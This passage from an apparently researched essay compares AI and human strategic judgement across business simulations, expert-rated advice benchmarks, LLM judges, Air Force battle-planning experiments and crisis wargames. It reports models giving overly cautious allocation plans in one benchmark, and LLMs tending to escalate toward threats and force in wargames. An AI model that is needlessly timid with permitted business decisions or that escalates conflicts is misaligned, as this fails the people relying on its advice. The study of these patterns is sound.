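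Both modes are defensible. Real chief executives do lose their jobs over missed forecasts, and avoiding that is a skill. But one rule changed which model looked like the best strategist, and a very recent model won without it. These results weaken the general claim that newer models are worse at strategy. They also mean a firm can't assume a new version will do as well as the one it replaces. The published runs ended in December 2025, so they include no model released in 2026.

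### The car industry in 2024

An earlier experiment at Cambridge found almost the opposite weakness. Between February and July 2024, 344 students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank ran virtual car companies in a simulation of the American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game. Players had to make their company as valuable as possible without being fired by a virtual board, and each round allowed more than 500,000 combinations of decisions.

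The researchers compared GPT-4o with the best two students and the best two managers. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the model beat them on almost every measure, including car design and cost control. But the virtual board fired it sooner than any of the students. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could, and it performed badly when the simulation introduced the Covid-19 market slump. The best students had expanded their companies more carefully and kept room to adapt.

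The researchers concluded that human intuition and foresight are still necessary in a crisis. Their results only partly support this, and caution seems to have mattered more than being human. The managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o and also lost their jobs sooner than the students did. If experience reliably helped people foresee shocks, the managers should have foreseen them better than the students.

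Caution helped players survive because the designers had put a pandemic into the game. Without one, GPT-4o's aggressive strategy might have done best on survival too. Every player faced the same slump, so the experiment shows only how they coped with that one shock, however many people played. A fairer test would vary the timing and size of the shocks and include runs with none.

The comparison also includes only four people. They were chosen because they had done well, so they are a harder standard than the average player. Strategize.inc designed the game, and two of the article's four authors work there, one as its founder. GPT-4o is now several generations old. The experiment is useful mainly as a contrast to the battery company, where the weaker models were too cautious about the new technology. Together, the two results are evidence against the idea that machines have one typical style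 of strategy.

### Four advisers and a chief executive

In both simulations the data came from a single source, but a real chief executive also has to weigh advice from colleagues who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) tests how language models do this. In 13 scenarios at seven fictional companies, the model has to move money between business units after reading recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knows something the others don't.

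Fixed rules score each plan on whether it reconciles the advice, is suitably bold, takes account of earlier decisions, and respects limits such as a minimum budget for each unit. In one scenario, a unit's market is growing quickly, but the company has only 8.2 months of cash left and a lot of debt. The head of marketing wants to move 20% to 25% of the money, while the head of finance warns that lenders may object. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing advice, moved 21% and scored 54. Nemotron-9B moved only 6% and scored 61.

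The table gives the results for all five models. The third column is a simple average of the four published part scores:

| Model | Published overall score | Simple average of the four parts | Plans not bold enough (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 73.9 | 78.3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.9 | 78.5 | 4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 67.2 | 72.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.8 | 69.8 | 4 |
| Nemotron-9B | 63.9 | 66.3 | 5 |

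The top two change places between the second and third columns, so here too the winner depends on how the scorer combines the parts. Each model also played each scenario only once, which makes small differences unreliable.

Excessive caution was the most common fault, found in 21 of the 65 plans, but Dai and colleagues set the threshold for what counted as too cautious. They justify the emphasis on boldness partly by citing research from the consultancy McKinsey, which found that firms created more value if they moved more of their capital between business units over a decade. That is a correlation, and successful firms may have more good investments to move money into.

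The benchmark's results can't show whether LLMs can be chief executives, which is the question in its title. No executives or students took the test, so nobody knows whether a person would score higher or lower than 74 points. Dai and colleagues list a human baseline as future work. The models tested were also mostly small, and far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

The same gap affects tests in which AI agents run shops. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five LLM agents each manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Four of the five earned less than a fixed rule for controlling stock. Meehl's formulas similarly beat clinicians, partly through consistency. But human shopkeepers might also have lost to the rule. Restocking machines is a routine task with quick feedback, so performance on it is weak evidence about strategic decisions. When Shi and colleagues divided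 the returns by the cost of running each model, the ranking changed again.

### From a score to a real firm

None of these studies measured how closely simulation scores correlate with performance in a real company. Suppose that both follow a bell curve across executives and correlate at 0.3. An executive who scores one standard deviation higher than another in the simulation then has only about a 59% chance of also doing better in reality. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 70%. Measuring the correlation would take many executives and years of company results, and luck in those results would make even a very good simulation look like a weak predictor.

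A correlation found among people might not apply to machines. Human abilities tend to occur together, so a person who plays Stratego at championship level can also read a contract and calm an angry supplier. Ataraxos can only play Stratego. LLMs have much broader abilities, but a model that runs the battery company well may still fail at a part of the job that any competent manager finds easy.

The simulations leave out some of those parts. Allen and McDonald point out that their players have no real rivals, only news of competition and pressure on prices. The program also gives the model all the relevant data, so the model never has to decide what to find out. It doesn't have to win over colleagues or carry out its own plan over several years either. Military wargames have human opponents more often, but it is also unclear how far their results apply to real decisions.

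Csaszar and colleagues object that a simulation's designer decides in advance which strategies succeed. This objection applies especially to simulations built for teaching. Back Bay Battery teaches students why established firms should invest in new technology before it is profitable, so it is designed to reward well-timed investment. Many real technologies never repay the investment, and a good strategist has to judge which ones are worth funding. In this simulation, a player who always funded new technology without looking at the evidence would appear to have better judgement than GPT-5.

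Researchers could fix this with a family of simulations in which the new technology sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, with realistic clues in the customer data. A strategist who always invests the same way, regardless of the clues, would then do badly overall, even if the habit works well in a single scenario. Allen and McDonald similarly propose using a program to generate scenarios with varying conditions, so that neither people nor models can memorise the solution.

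Simulations are already useful for finding faults. Researchers can change one condition and see whether a model's decisions change, which nobody can do with a chief executive. If a model repeatedly underfunds new products in a simulated company, the model's owners have good reason to check for the same pattern before asking it about a real research budget. A high score is less informative, because the real decision may depend on something the simulation's designers left out.

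## Whose strategic advice do experts rate higher?

Experts can rate advice even on problems that nobody could simulate. Two large studies of such ratings reached opposite results. In the 2024 study, investors slightly preferred business plans completed by an early LLM over the entrepreneurs' own. In the 2026 study, experts strongly preferred human answers over those of far more capable models. The results differ mostly because the studies chose different people, problems and scoring rules.

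### How raters score advice

In a blind comparison, raters aren't told whether a person or a machine wrote each answer, although they may guess from its style. They can use a rubric to score each answer on general qualities, such as sound reasoning, or a checklist of specific points that a good answer to the problem should contain. In a preference ranking, they put the answers in order from best to worst.

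*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) used all three methods, and one of its examples shows how much the choice of method matters. The head of a German grocery chain wants to raise its profit margin from 6% to 7% and its revenue by 20% within five years. The options are to open 300 stores in northern Italy, to form a joint venture there, or to invest mainly in Germany and test Italy with 40 leased stores. A model wrote a memo recommending the last option. On a rubric of five qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, one expert's scores averaged 4.2 and another's 1.8. They nearly agreed on the checklist, giving the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

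Most of the memo's arithmetic is right. For example, it correctly puts the company's debt after opening 300 stores at about 5.5 times yearly earnings, well above the company's limit of 4. But it relies on existing stores growing by 2% to 3% a year, which comes to only 10% to 16% over five years, and it doesn't quantify where the rest of the 20% would come from. Both experts gave its reasoning low marks. The checklist also required a breakdown of investment over the five years and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, although the model was asked only for a one-page memo recommending one option. The score of 2 out of 8 therefore partly measures whether the model included things it wasn't asked for.

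### Business plans that a model completed

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans from applicants to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each plan's opening section, in which the entrepreneur had already framed the customer's problem, and had it write the solution, the market and the plan for reaching customers. To make the comparison fairer, they used an LLM to correct typing errors in the human plans and chose AI versions of similar length.

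In an online study, 250 people with investing experience each rated all ten ventures, seeing either the human or the AI version of each at random. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. Investors recommended 57% of the human versions for the accelerator, and about 5 percentage points more of the AI versions. Both differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score for an AI version is higher than one for a human version about 54% of the time.

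The advantage came entirely from the weaker applicants. The AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the plans the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than the plans it had accepted. The advantage also came more from presentation and detail than from ideas. Csaszar and colleagues report that the AI versions led by 0.23 standard deviations on both writing quality and the execution plan, but by only 0.02 on innovation, which is indistinguishable from zero.

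The raters had made an average of only 3.7 investments each. Their 2,500 ratings cover just ten ventures, which greatly limits what we can conclude about start-ups in general. As a check, the researchers found that raters preferred the human plans the accelerator had accepted to those it had rejected, by 0.55 standard deviations. This shows that the raters agreed with the accelerator's staff, but not that either group could recognise a business that would succeed.

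### 413 executive problems

For EuroExec, 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 problems based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points. Six models answered the problems but could not search the web or ask questions. Two experts graded each answer blind. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. A model solved a problem if its rubric score averaged at least 3 out of 5 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most problems, 56.9%. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large solved the fewest, 18.4%.

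For 33 of the problems, the authors also wrote their own ideal answers, and two other experts graded these blind alongside the models' answers. The results for those 33 problems were:

| | Solved | Ranked first | Rubric score (1 to 5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 92.4% | 74.2% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 39.4% | 9.1% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 6.1% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
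| Mistral Large | 13.6% | 1.5% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

In their main results, Arnal and colleagues compare the human score of 92.4% on 33 problems with Fable 5's 56.9% on all 413. But the models did worse on those 33 problems than on the rest, so the gap on the same problems is 53 points rather than 36.

Most of that gap comes from the checklist. On the rubric, Fable 5 was only 0.29 points behind the experts and well above the pass mark of 3, so it probably failed most problems by missing too many checklist points. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. An equally experienced expert who had not seen the checklist might have scored much lower. No such expert took part, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects better judgement.

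The preference rankings are stronger evidence for the human answers, because graders could prefer an answer for any reason. They ranked the human answer first in 49 of 66 rankings and Fable 5 first in six. But the graders also had to mark every answer against the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences.

### Problems selected because a model failed them

A problem could enter the benchmark only if Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did badly on it. Another model marked Haiku's answers against the problem's checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average over five attempts, the author had to rewrite the problem, the checklist or both. This took about 30 tries on average.

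A filter like this helps to distinguish strong models from each other, but it means the scores can't show how often models give executives good advice. Suppose a small model can solve 60% of the problems executives really face. A stronger model solves 90% of those, and half of the ones that defeat the small model. Its true success rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%,

but a benchmark that keeps only the small model's failures would put it at 50%. EuroExec had no matching filter to remove problems that human experts found easy.

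One of the rejected problems fits the definition of a strategic decision well: an American software company can enter only one European country, has a limited budget, and can't reverse the choice for three years. Haiku met 96% of the checklist, which asked for general virtues such as judging every country by the same standard. Authors who wanted a problem accepted therefore had a reason to replace general criteria with specific points that a model was unlikely to guess. An automated check rejected some checklists for testing things unrelated to the question, which limits this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

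### How far the graders agreed

Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between the two graders with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of answers and subtracts the share that the graders put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. The result was between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the scoring method. Without ties, the graders therefore agreed on

(1 + 0.34) ÷ 2 = 67%

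to about 72% of pairs, where coin flips would agree on 50%. A firm that asks one expert which of two strategy memos is better should expect a second expert to disagree nearly a third of the time.

Random disagreements among graders largely cancel out over hundreds of problems. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same order of models. But averaging can't remove a bias that most graders share, or one built into the checklists.

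Arnal and colleagues chose the expert graders through CV checks and interviews but paid them at the level of early-career professionals, so the graders may not have been people who usually advise boards. All five authors work for Sovrano AI, an AI company, which is a good reason to want an independent replication.

These objections least affect the ranking of the six models, since all of them were tested on the same problems and checklists. The study is also good evidence that the models left out many points that people with first-hand experience considered essential. However, it doesn't establish the broader conclusion that leading models fall short of the professional standard for executive work, because the problems were ones a model had already failed and the people who wrote the human answers knew the marking scheme.

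### Why the two studies disagree

Better technology can't explain the difference, because the weaker model did better against people. GPT-3.5 was already outdated when investors read its plans in 2024, and Fable 5 is far more capable. The designs differ in ways that matter more:

| | Business plans (2024) | EuroExec (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Applicants to an accelerator, half of them rejected | Experts writing about cases they knew |
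| Choice of problems | Random, from complete applications of typical length | Only problems that a small model had failed |
| What raters scored | How convincing the whole plan was | General quality and specific points |
| Who knew the specific points | Nobody, as there were none | The human writers |
| Result | Model slightly ahead | Humans far ahead |

The human baseline is probably the main reason the results differ. In the 2024 study, the model had no advantage over applicants the accelerator had accepted, and EuroExec used an even stronger human standard. Both results can be true, because a model may write a more convincing plan than a typical founder and still miss a step that a German manager would know about, such as consulting the works council that represents employees. Neither study compared models with chief executives or tracked what happened when someone acted on the advice.

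### Can a model list what matters?

Raters have also assessed an earlier step in a decision, deciding what the organisation wants. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert took six published cases where specialists had listed objectives for an organisation or a public policy, on subjects such as military energy use and evacuating large buildings. They had GPT-4o Mini, a small model, write its own lists and scored these from 1 to 7 on nine criteria. The lists were easy to understand, with a median score of 6.25, but scored only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness.

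The most common mistake was confusing means with ends. For self-driving cars, the model listed "Minimize Response Time" as an objective, but a fast response matters mainly because it prevents accidents. A decision-maker who scores each option on both response time and safety therefore counts the same benefit twice. The furniture maker would make the same mistake by counting both the number of Polish shops and the profit they bring. Telling the model to list only ends barely helped, but step-by-step guidance combined with an expert's critique helped considerably, and in two cases cut the list to six objectives.

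INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, concludes that AI's objectives fall short "unless humans intervene". The evidence is limited because Simon and Siebert scored the lists themselves, knowing that a model had written every one, although researchers from the original papers reviewed the scores. They also judged completeness largely by comparison with the specialists' own lists, which gives the specialists the same kind of advantage that the checklist authors had in EuroExec. The model came closest to a complete list on military energy, where the specialists had taken their objectives from public documents that may have been in its training data.

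They didn't score any lists by ordinary managers either. Ralph Keeney, who developed the method behind the nine criteria, read the model's two lists for evacuating buildings and called them "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a proper analysis. His judgement implies that the model would do better than most people but worse than a specialist, much as the two larger studies suggest.

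### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

Researchers also use experts as a standard for judging how well AI evaluates strategies. In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition and compared its scores with the average scores from 137 venture capitalists. This study produced the correlation of 0.52 mentioned earlier. Agreement was highest on the financial plan (0.57) and lowest on innovation (0.21).

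Individual investors agreed with each other at only about 0.25, which seems to make the model a better judge than an investor. Part of that difference is arithmetic. Each plan had about four judges, and their average contains less random error than one judge's score, so almost any sensible score will correlate better with it. If single judges correlate at 0.25, one judge will correlate with the average of four others at

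0.25 × √4 ÷ √(1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.38.

The model is still ahead of that, but by much less.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested several LLMs as judges on two sets of 60 business models. Each LLM read two business models from the same industry and picked the one more likely to succeed. A single answer was often unreliable. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the share of pairs in which an LLM made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order ranged from 29.9% to 80.9%. Choosing at random would give 50%. At 29.9%, the LLM was mostly choosing by position, regardless of the text.

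Combining many answers from different models and prompts largely fixed this. The combined rankings correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts in both sets. The top-ranked business model matched the experts' top choice in five of ten industries in one set and four of ten in the other. With an average of six candidates per industry, random picks would match in fewer than two.

Agreement is useful to a firm that wants a cheap imitation of its experts, but it sets only loose limits on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the experts' ratings correlate at 0.3 with how ventures eventually perform, and the AI's ratings correlate at 0.67 with the experts'. The AI's own correlation with performance could then be anywhere in the range

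0.67 × 0.3 ± √[(1 − 0.67²) × (1 − 0.3²)],

which runs from −0.51 to 0.91. The extremes are unlikely, but agreement alone can't rule them out. A model that copied the experts perfectly would also be stuck at their accuracy of 0.3. To judge ventures better than the experts, it would have to disagree with them, and a study of agreement would count this against it.

An accuracy of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for experts. In the Kickstarter tournament, where the results were known, the three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

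### Polish, length and number of ideas

Good writing can raise scores for unrelated qualities through the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects every individual score. This may have helped the AI business plans, which scored higher for writing than the entrepreneurs' plans even after the researchers had removed the entrepreneurs' typing errors. In EuroExec, scores for each rubric quality correlated at between 0.63 and 0.82 with the average of the others. A halo effect would produce correlations like these, but they would also appear if good advisers tended to be good at everything. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have raters score plain and polished versions of the same advice.

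Length seems to have mattered little in EuroExec, where longer answers scored only slightly higher (a correlation of about 0.1). But raters can also reward other kinds of quantity, such as the number of proposals. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a product design experiment in which 148 three-person teams had one period for finding ideas and another for selecting and developing the best. Some teams could use an LLM for 15 minutes early, while finding ideas, and others for 15 minutes late, while selecting. Four expert raters scored the early users 0.62 standard deviations higher. The late users did no better than teams without AI, within the margin of error, but they submitted 73% more proposals. Adding 0.1 points per proposal to each team's score put the late users ahead of the teams without AI.

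### Why AI judges don't solve the problem

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have one model grade another's advice. In EuroExec, DeepSeek v4-Pro agreed with individual experts more closely (0.47 to 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the differences, with a gap of 1.8 points between the best and worst rubric scores, compared with 1.1 for the experts.

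The agreement is probably closer because the AI judge marks more consistently than a person does, which makes it a good substitute when the aim is to reproduce an average expert ranking. Arnal and colleagues attribute the closer agreement to the wider spread of scores, but this is unlikely because rank correlations ignore how far apart the scores are.

An AI judge can also miss something that human experts notice. Huang and colleagues had ten leading models score the same product designs. The models' scores showed the benefit of using AI but not the harm of using it too late, which was the main finding from the human raters. The models largely agreed with each other, so a firm that relied on them would have had no sign that they had missed something. Huang and colleagues also cite research showing that AI judges can favour long answers and text they wrote themselves.

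The results depend on how researchers set up the LLM judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that minor choices, such as the wording of the prompt or which model does the scoring, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. If the rubric is vague, a model may score surface features such as fluent or promotional language. Researchers who try several prompts and report only one can therefore get almost any result, even unintentionally. The paper recommends sampling across several prompts and models. It advises against using LLM scores at all where the right answer is uncertain and experts disagree for good reasons, which is the case for much strategic advice.

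## Are machine-made military plans better than human ones?

Some parts of a military plan are easier to check than business advice, such as whether an aircraft carries enough fuel to reach its target and return. The US Air Force has used such checks to compare AI tools with its own personnel, and in its best-known result, the best tool's plans were workable about twice as often as people's. But a workable plan isn't necessarily a good one, and the Air Force has published little about how it scored the plans.

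### What a planning staff does

No commander can keep track of all the intelligence, terrain, supplies and forces that bear on a decision, so armies divide the work among a staff. Each section keeps a running estimate, in which it turns raw information on one subject into a judgement the commander can use. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) calls this estimate the basic unit of staff work. Planning starts with mission analysis, the military version of framing the problem, in which the staff works out what higher command wants, which limits apply, what it has to assume and what could go wrong.

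The staff then develops courses of action, which are options for carrying out the mission. Each sets out a sequence of moves and the support they need. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, Henley gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. Staffs test the options by playing through cycles of action, enemy reaction and counteraction, as Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes. The commander then picks one of the options.

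### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the Air Force ran three two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software teams built tools for one narrow step of planning. In DASH-2, that step was choosing the best available weapon for each target.

Staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But when Major General Robert Claude described the results to reporters that September, he said the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather, and people need more expertise to catch subtle errors than obvious ones.

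The official account is more upbeat. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and mentions errors only when noting that one small adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. About three in ten of that tool's recommendations were therefore invalid in the test. Both accounts can be true, because people write unworkable plans too, but neither includes the human error rate.

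The time needed to check the plans also matters. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check one option. The staff's three options then take 22 minutes, 16 to produce and 6 to check, and the machine's ten take just over 20. With checking included, the machine is less than four times as fast per option.

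### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 took place in September 2025, and the Air Force reported the results in January 2026. American, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. This time the tools had to plan whole sequences of action with supporting forces:

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
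| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan a sequence of actions and its support |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
| Time, machines | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under a minute |
| Workable options, people | No figure | 48% |
| Workable options, machines | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% is the best score among the seven teams' tools, while the 48% describes typical human performance, so some of the gap comes from picking the best tool. If all seven tools were really right 85% of the time and the Air Force scored 30 options from each, the best would score about 93% on average through luck alone. Common Dreams later wrote that "the AI system" achieved 97%, although there were seven.

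Neither Henley's article nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* gives the number of problems or options. If 97% is a simple percentage, the Air Force must have scored at least 29 of the best tool's options, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 97%. But the number of problems, which could be much smaller, matters more because options for the same problem can share a flaw. Luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap unless there were very few problems.

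It is also unclear who judged whether the plans were viable. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them, and neither article mentions whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. The Air Force is developing these tools and wants them to work, so blind scoring by outsiders would be more convincing.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, made clear to Breaking Defense that the human baseline was weak. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyberspace and the sea. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

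People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material so that its software could use them. The people often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. In a fairer test, they would also get the cleaned-up data in a searchable form. The result is still relevant to war, where junior officers face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, but it is weak evidence about experienced staffs with time to think.

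### Viable is not the same as best

A plan is viable if it could work within limits such as fuel, time and the available forces. Two plans can both be viable even if one would lose six aircraft and the other none. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good starting point. That description fits with a score of 97% only if a viable plan could still need a lot of work.

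A commander also carries out only one plan. If each human option has a 48% chance of being viable and the options fail independently, the chance that at least one of three is viable is

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%.

The figure for the best machine is almost 100%. The machine's lead is then 14 points instead of 49, as long as somebody can tell which options are viable. In practice, options from the same staff probably share some mistakes, which would make the lead larger.

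Playing the plans against an opponent would be a better test, because the opponent can exploit weaknesses that a reader might miss. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes planned wargames in which Marines and other service members would play against an AI-controlled enemy with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

The Air Force's newer experiments have added little evidence about the quality of plans. In May 2026 it linked three planning steps in an experiment called MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to one captain, a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took about a fifth of that time. But his team had practised for a week by then, and the participants were helping the developers improve the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that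 analysis of the data was "ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), the official report on another DASH experiment in July, includes no accuracy figures. In it, Ohlund says the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to strategic decisions, but a simple viability score will be less useful for them.

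### Two students against fourteen

Planning a single strike is a small part of a staff's work. Ohlund's team divides battle management into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is one of them. The US Army's Command and General Staff College tested AI on mission analysis, which comes earlier. In the test, described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students using the usual methods took about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour of setup. If everyone worked throughout, that is about 70 person-hours against four.

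The article rates the AI team's briefing as 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. A score of 100% would mean an exact match with the students' work, so the scale measures agreement rather than quality, and the article describes the AI team's mission statement as clearer than the students'. The agents' instructions had gaps, so the AI briefing lacked risk assessments, which would be a serious omission in a real headquarters. The time saved is the most useful result, because the comparison covers only one trial and one student staff.

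*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested mission analysis on a larger scale but without human competitors. It gave 20 LLMs long sets of documents on ten fictional crises and had another model mark their briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across the main models, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but only 33% of those that required a judgement that no document contained. About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a commander reading the brief might not notice.

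In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare separately for regime change, in case the president orders it. Mixing the two plans would support the claim by America's rivals that protecting civilians is an excuse to invade. One brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weak points and recommended publishing evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the central idea of the commander's approach.

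A score of 62% could be better or worse than a human staff's. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Expert markers also disagree. Four planners who marked the same sample reached a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If passes and fails were equally common, they would have agreed on about 71% of items. A brief by an excellent human staff would therefore probably lose many points too.

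The benchmark comes from Scale AI, which leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge project to build AI for large-scale military planning. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* also advertises faster planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, traces the 36% to tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization", in which teams with AI did work at least as good as the control groups'. These results remain a vendor's claim without the organisation's name, the number of teams or the scoring method.

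### Why tactical success may not carry upwards

Military thinkers distinguish three levels of war. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a strike on a radar station. The operational level links engagements into a campaign. At the strategic level, leaders decide what political result they want and whether force can achieve it. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) defines strategy as calculating the relationship between ends and means, and leaves open whether a machine could eventually do this. The DASH problems are mostly tactical, and mission analysis is operational.

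Better tactics help to win a war only as far as the strategy behind them is sound. Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance of giving in if bombing misses its main targets and a 25% chance if bombing destroys them. A planning tool raises the chance of destroying them from 50% to 95%. The chance that the enemy gives in then rises by only

(0.95 − 0.50) × (25% − 20%) ≈ 2 percentage points.

If the destruction hardens the enemy's resolve, so that its chance of giving in falls to 15%, the better tool makes victory about 2 percentage points less likely, which no viability score for the strikes would show.

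### The air war on Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a disputed example of this problem. American forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to support targeting. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that AI-aided strategic bombing failed because it didn't make Iran submit, but he accepts that AI is useful in tactical fighting. In 2020, for instance, a program beat an elite American pilot in all five simulated dogfights.

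Arquilla also blames the pace of AI-assisted targeting for deadly mistakes. On the first day, a strike killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at an Iranian primary school. The targeting data dated from before the school opened, and nobody checked it against recent satellite images. He calculates that about 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each, but that assumes people review targets one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour per target, so the average alone doesn't show that reviewers were rushed. Common Dreams blames the people who failed to update the database and who built their battle plans around Maven.

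Others judge the campaign more favourably, at least in part. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, says an AI tool has "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). This is a tactical benefit, so it is compatible with Arquilla's argument. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disagrees with Arquilla more directly, arguing that air power may well be enough if the aim is only to wreck nuclear sites and missile forces and set Iran back for some years, rather than to change the regime or its policies.

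The dispute is therefore largely about what the United States was trying to achieve. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that Iran didn't need to win the "war of destruction", only to make the United States think winning it wasn't worthwhile. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* called the air campaign tactically impressive while the war dragged on and the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed. If the aim was to coerce Iran or keep the strait open, the number of targets destroyed was a poor measure of progress.

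The campaign is weak evidence about whether machines or people plan better. Nobody can observe the same war without AI, and the result might have been similar, since Arquilla himself describes how bombing planned by people also failed to bring victory in Korea and Vietnam. In his account, AI sped up the choice of targets, but the faith in strategic bombing came from generals and politicians.

Human experts also have a poor record of predicting whether bombing will achieve its political aim. In 2020 David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote a column titled "War With Iran Could Be Sharp & Short With Fifth Gen Aircraft", which the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* cites as typical of air power's advocates. To compare machines with such experts at the strategic level, researchers would have to ask both for this prediction before a war.

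## What do crisis wargames show about machine judgement?

In a crisis wargame, players take the roles of national leaders in a simulated confrontation and decide whether to negotiate, threaten or attack. Researchers have put LLMs in those roles in several games since 2023. The models often escalate, moving from talks towards threats and force, and some of their choices differ from those of security experts. It is much harder to tell whether they choose worse, because only one of the main studies had people play the same game, and that game was deliberately designed to have no right choice.

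### Eight nations and 27 actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had LLMs govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each game, one model played all eight nations. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations: after an invasion, after a cyberattack, and with no conflict.

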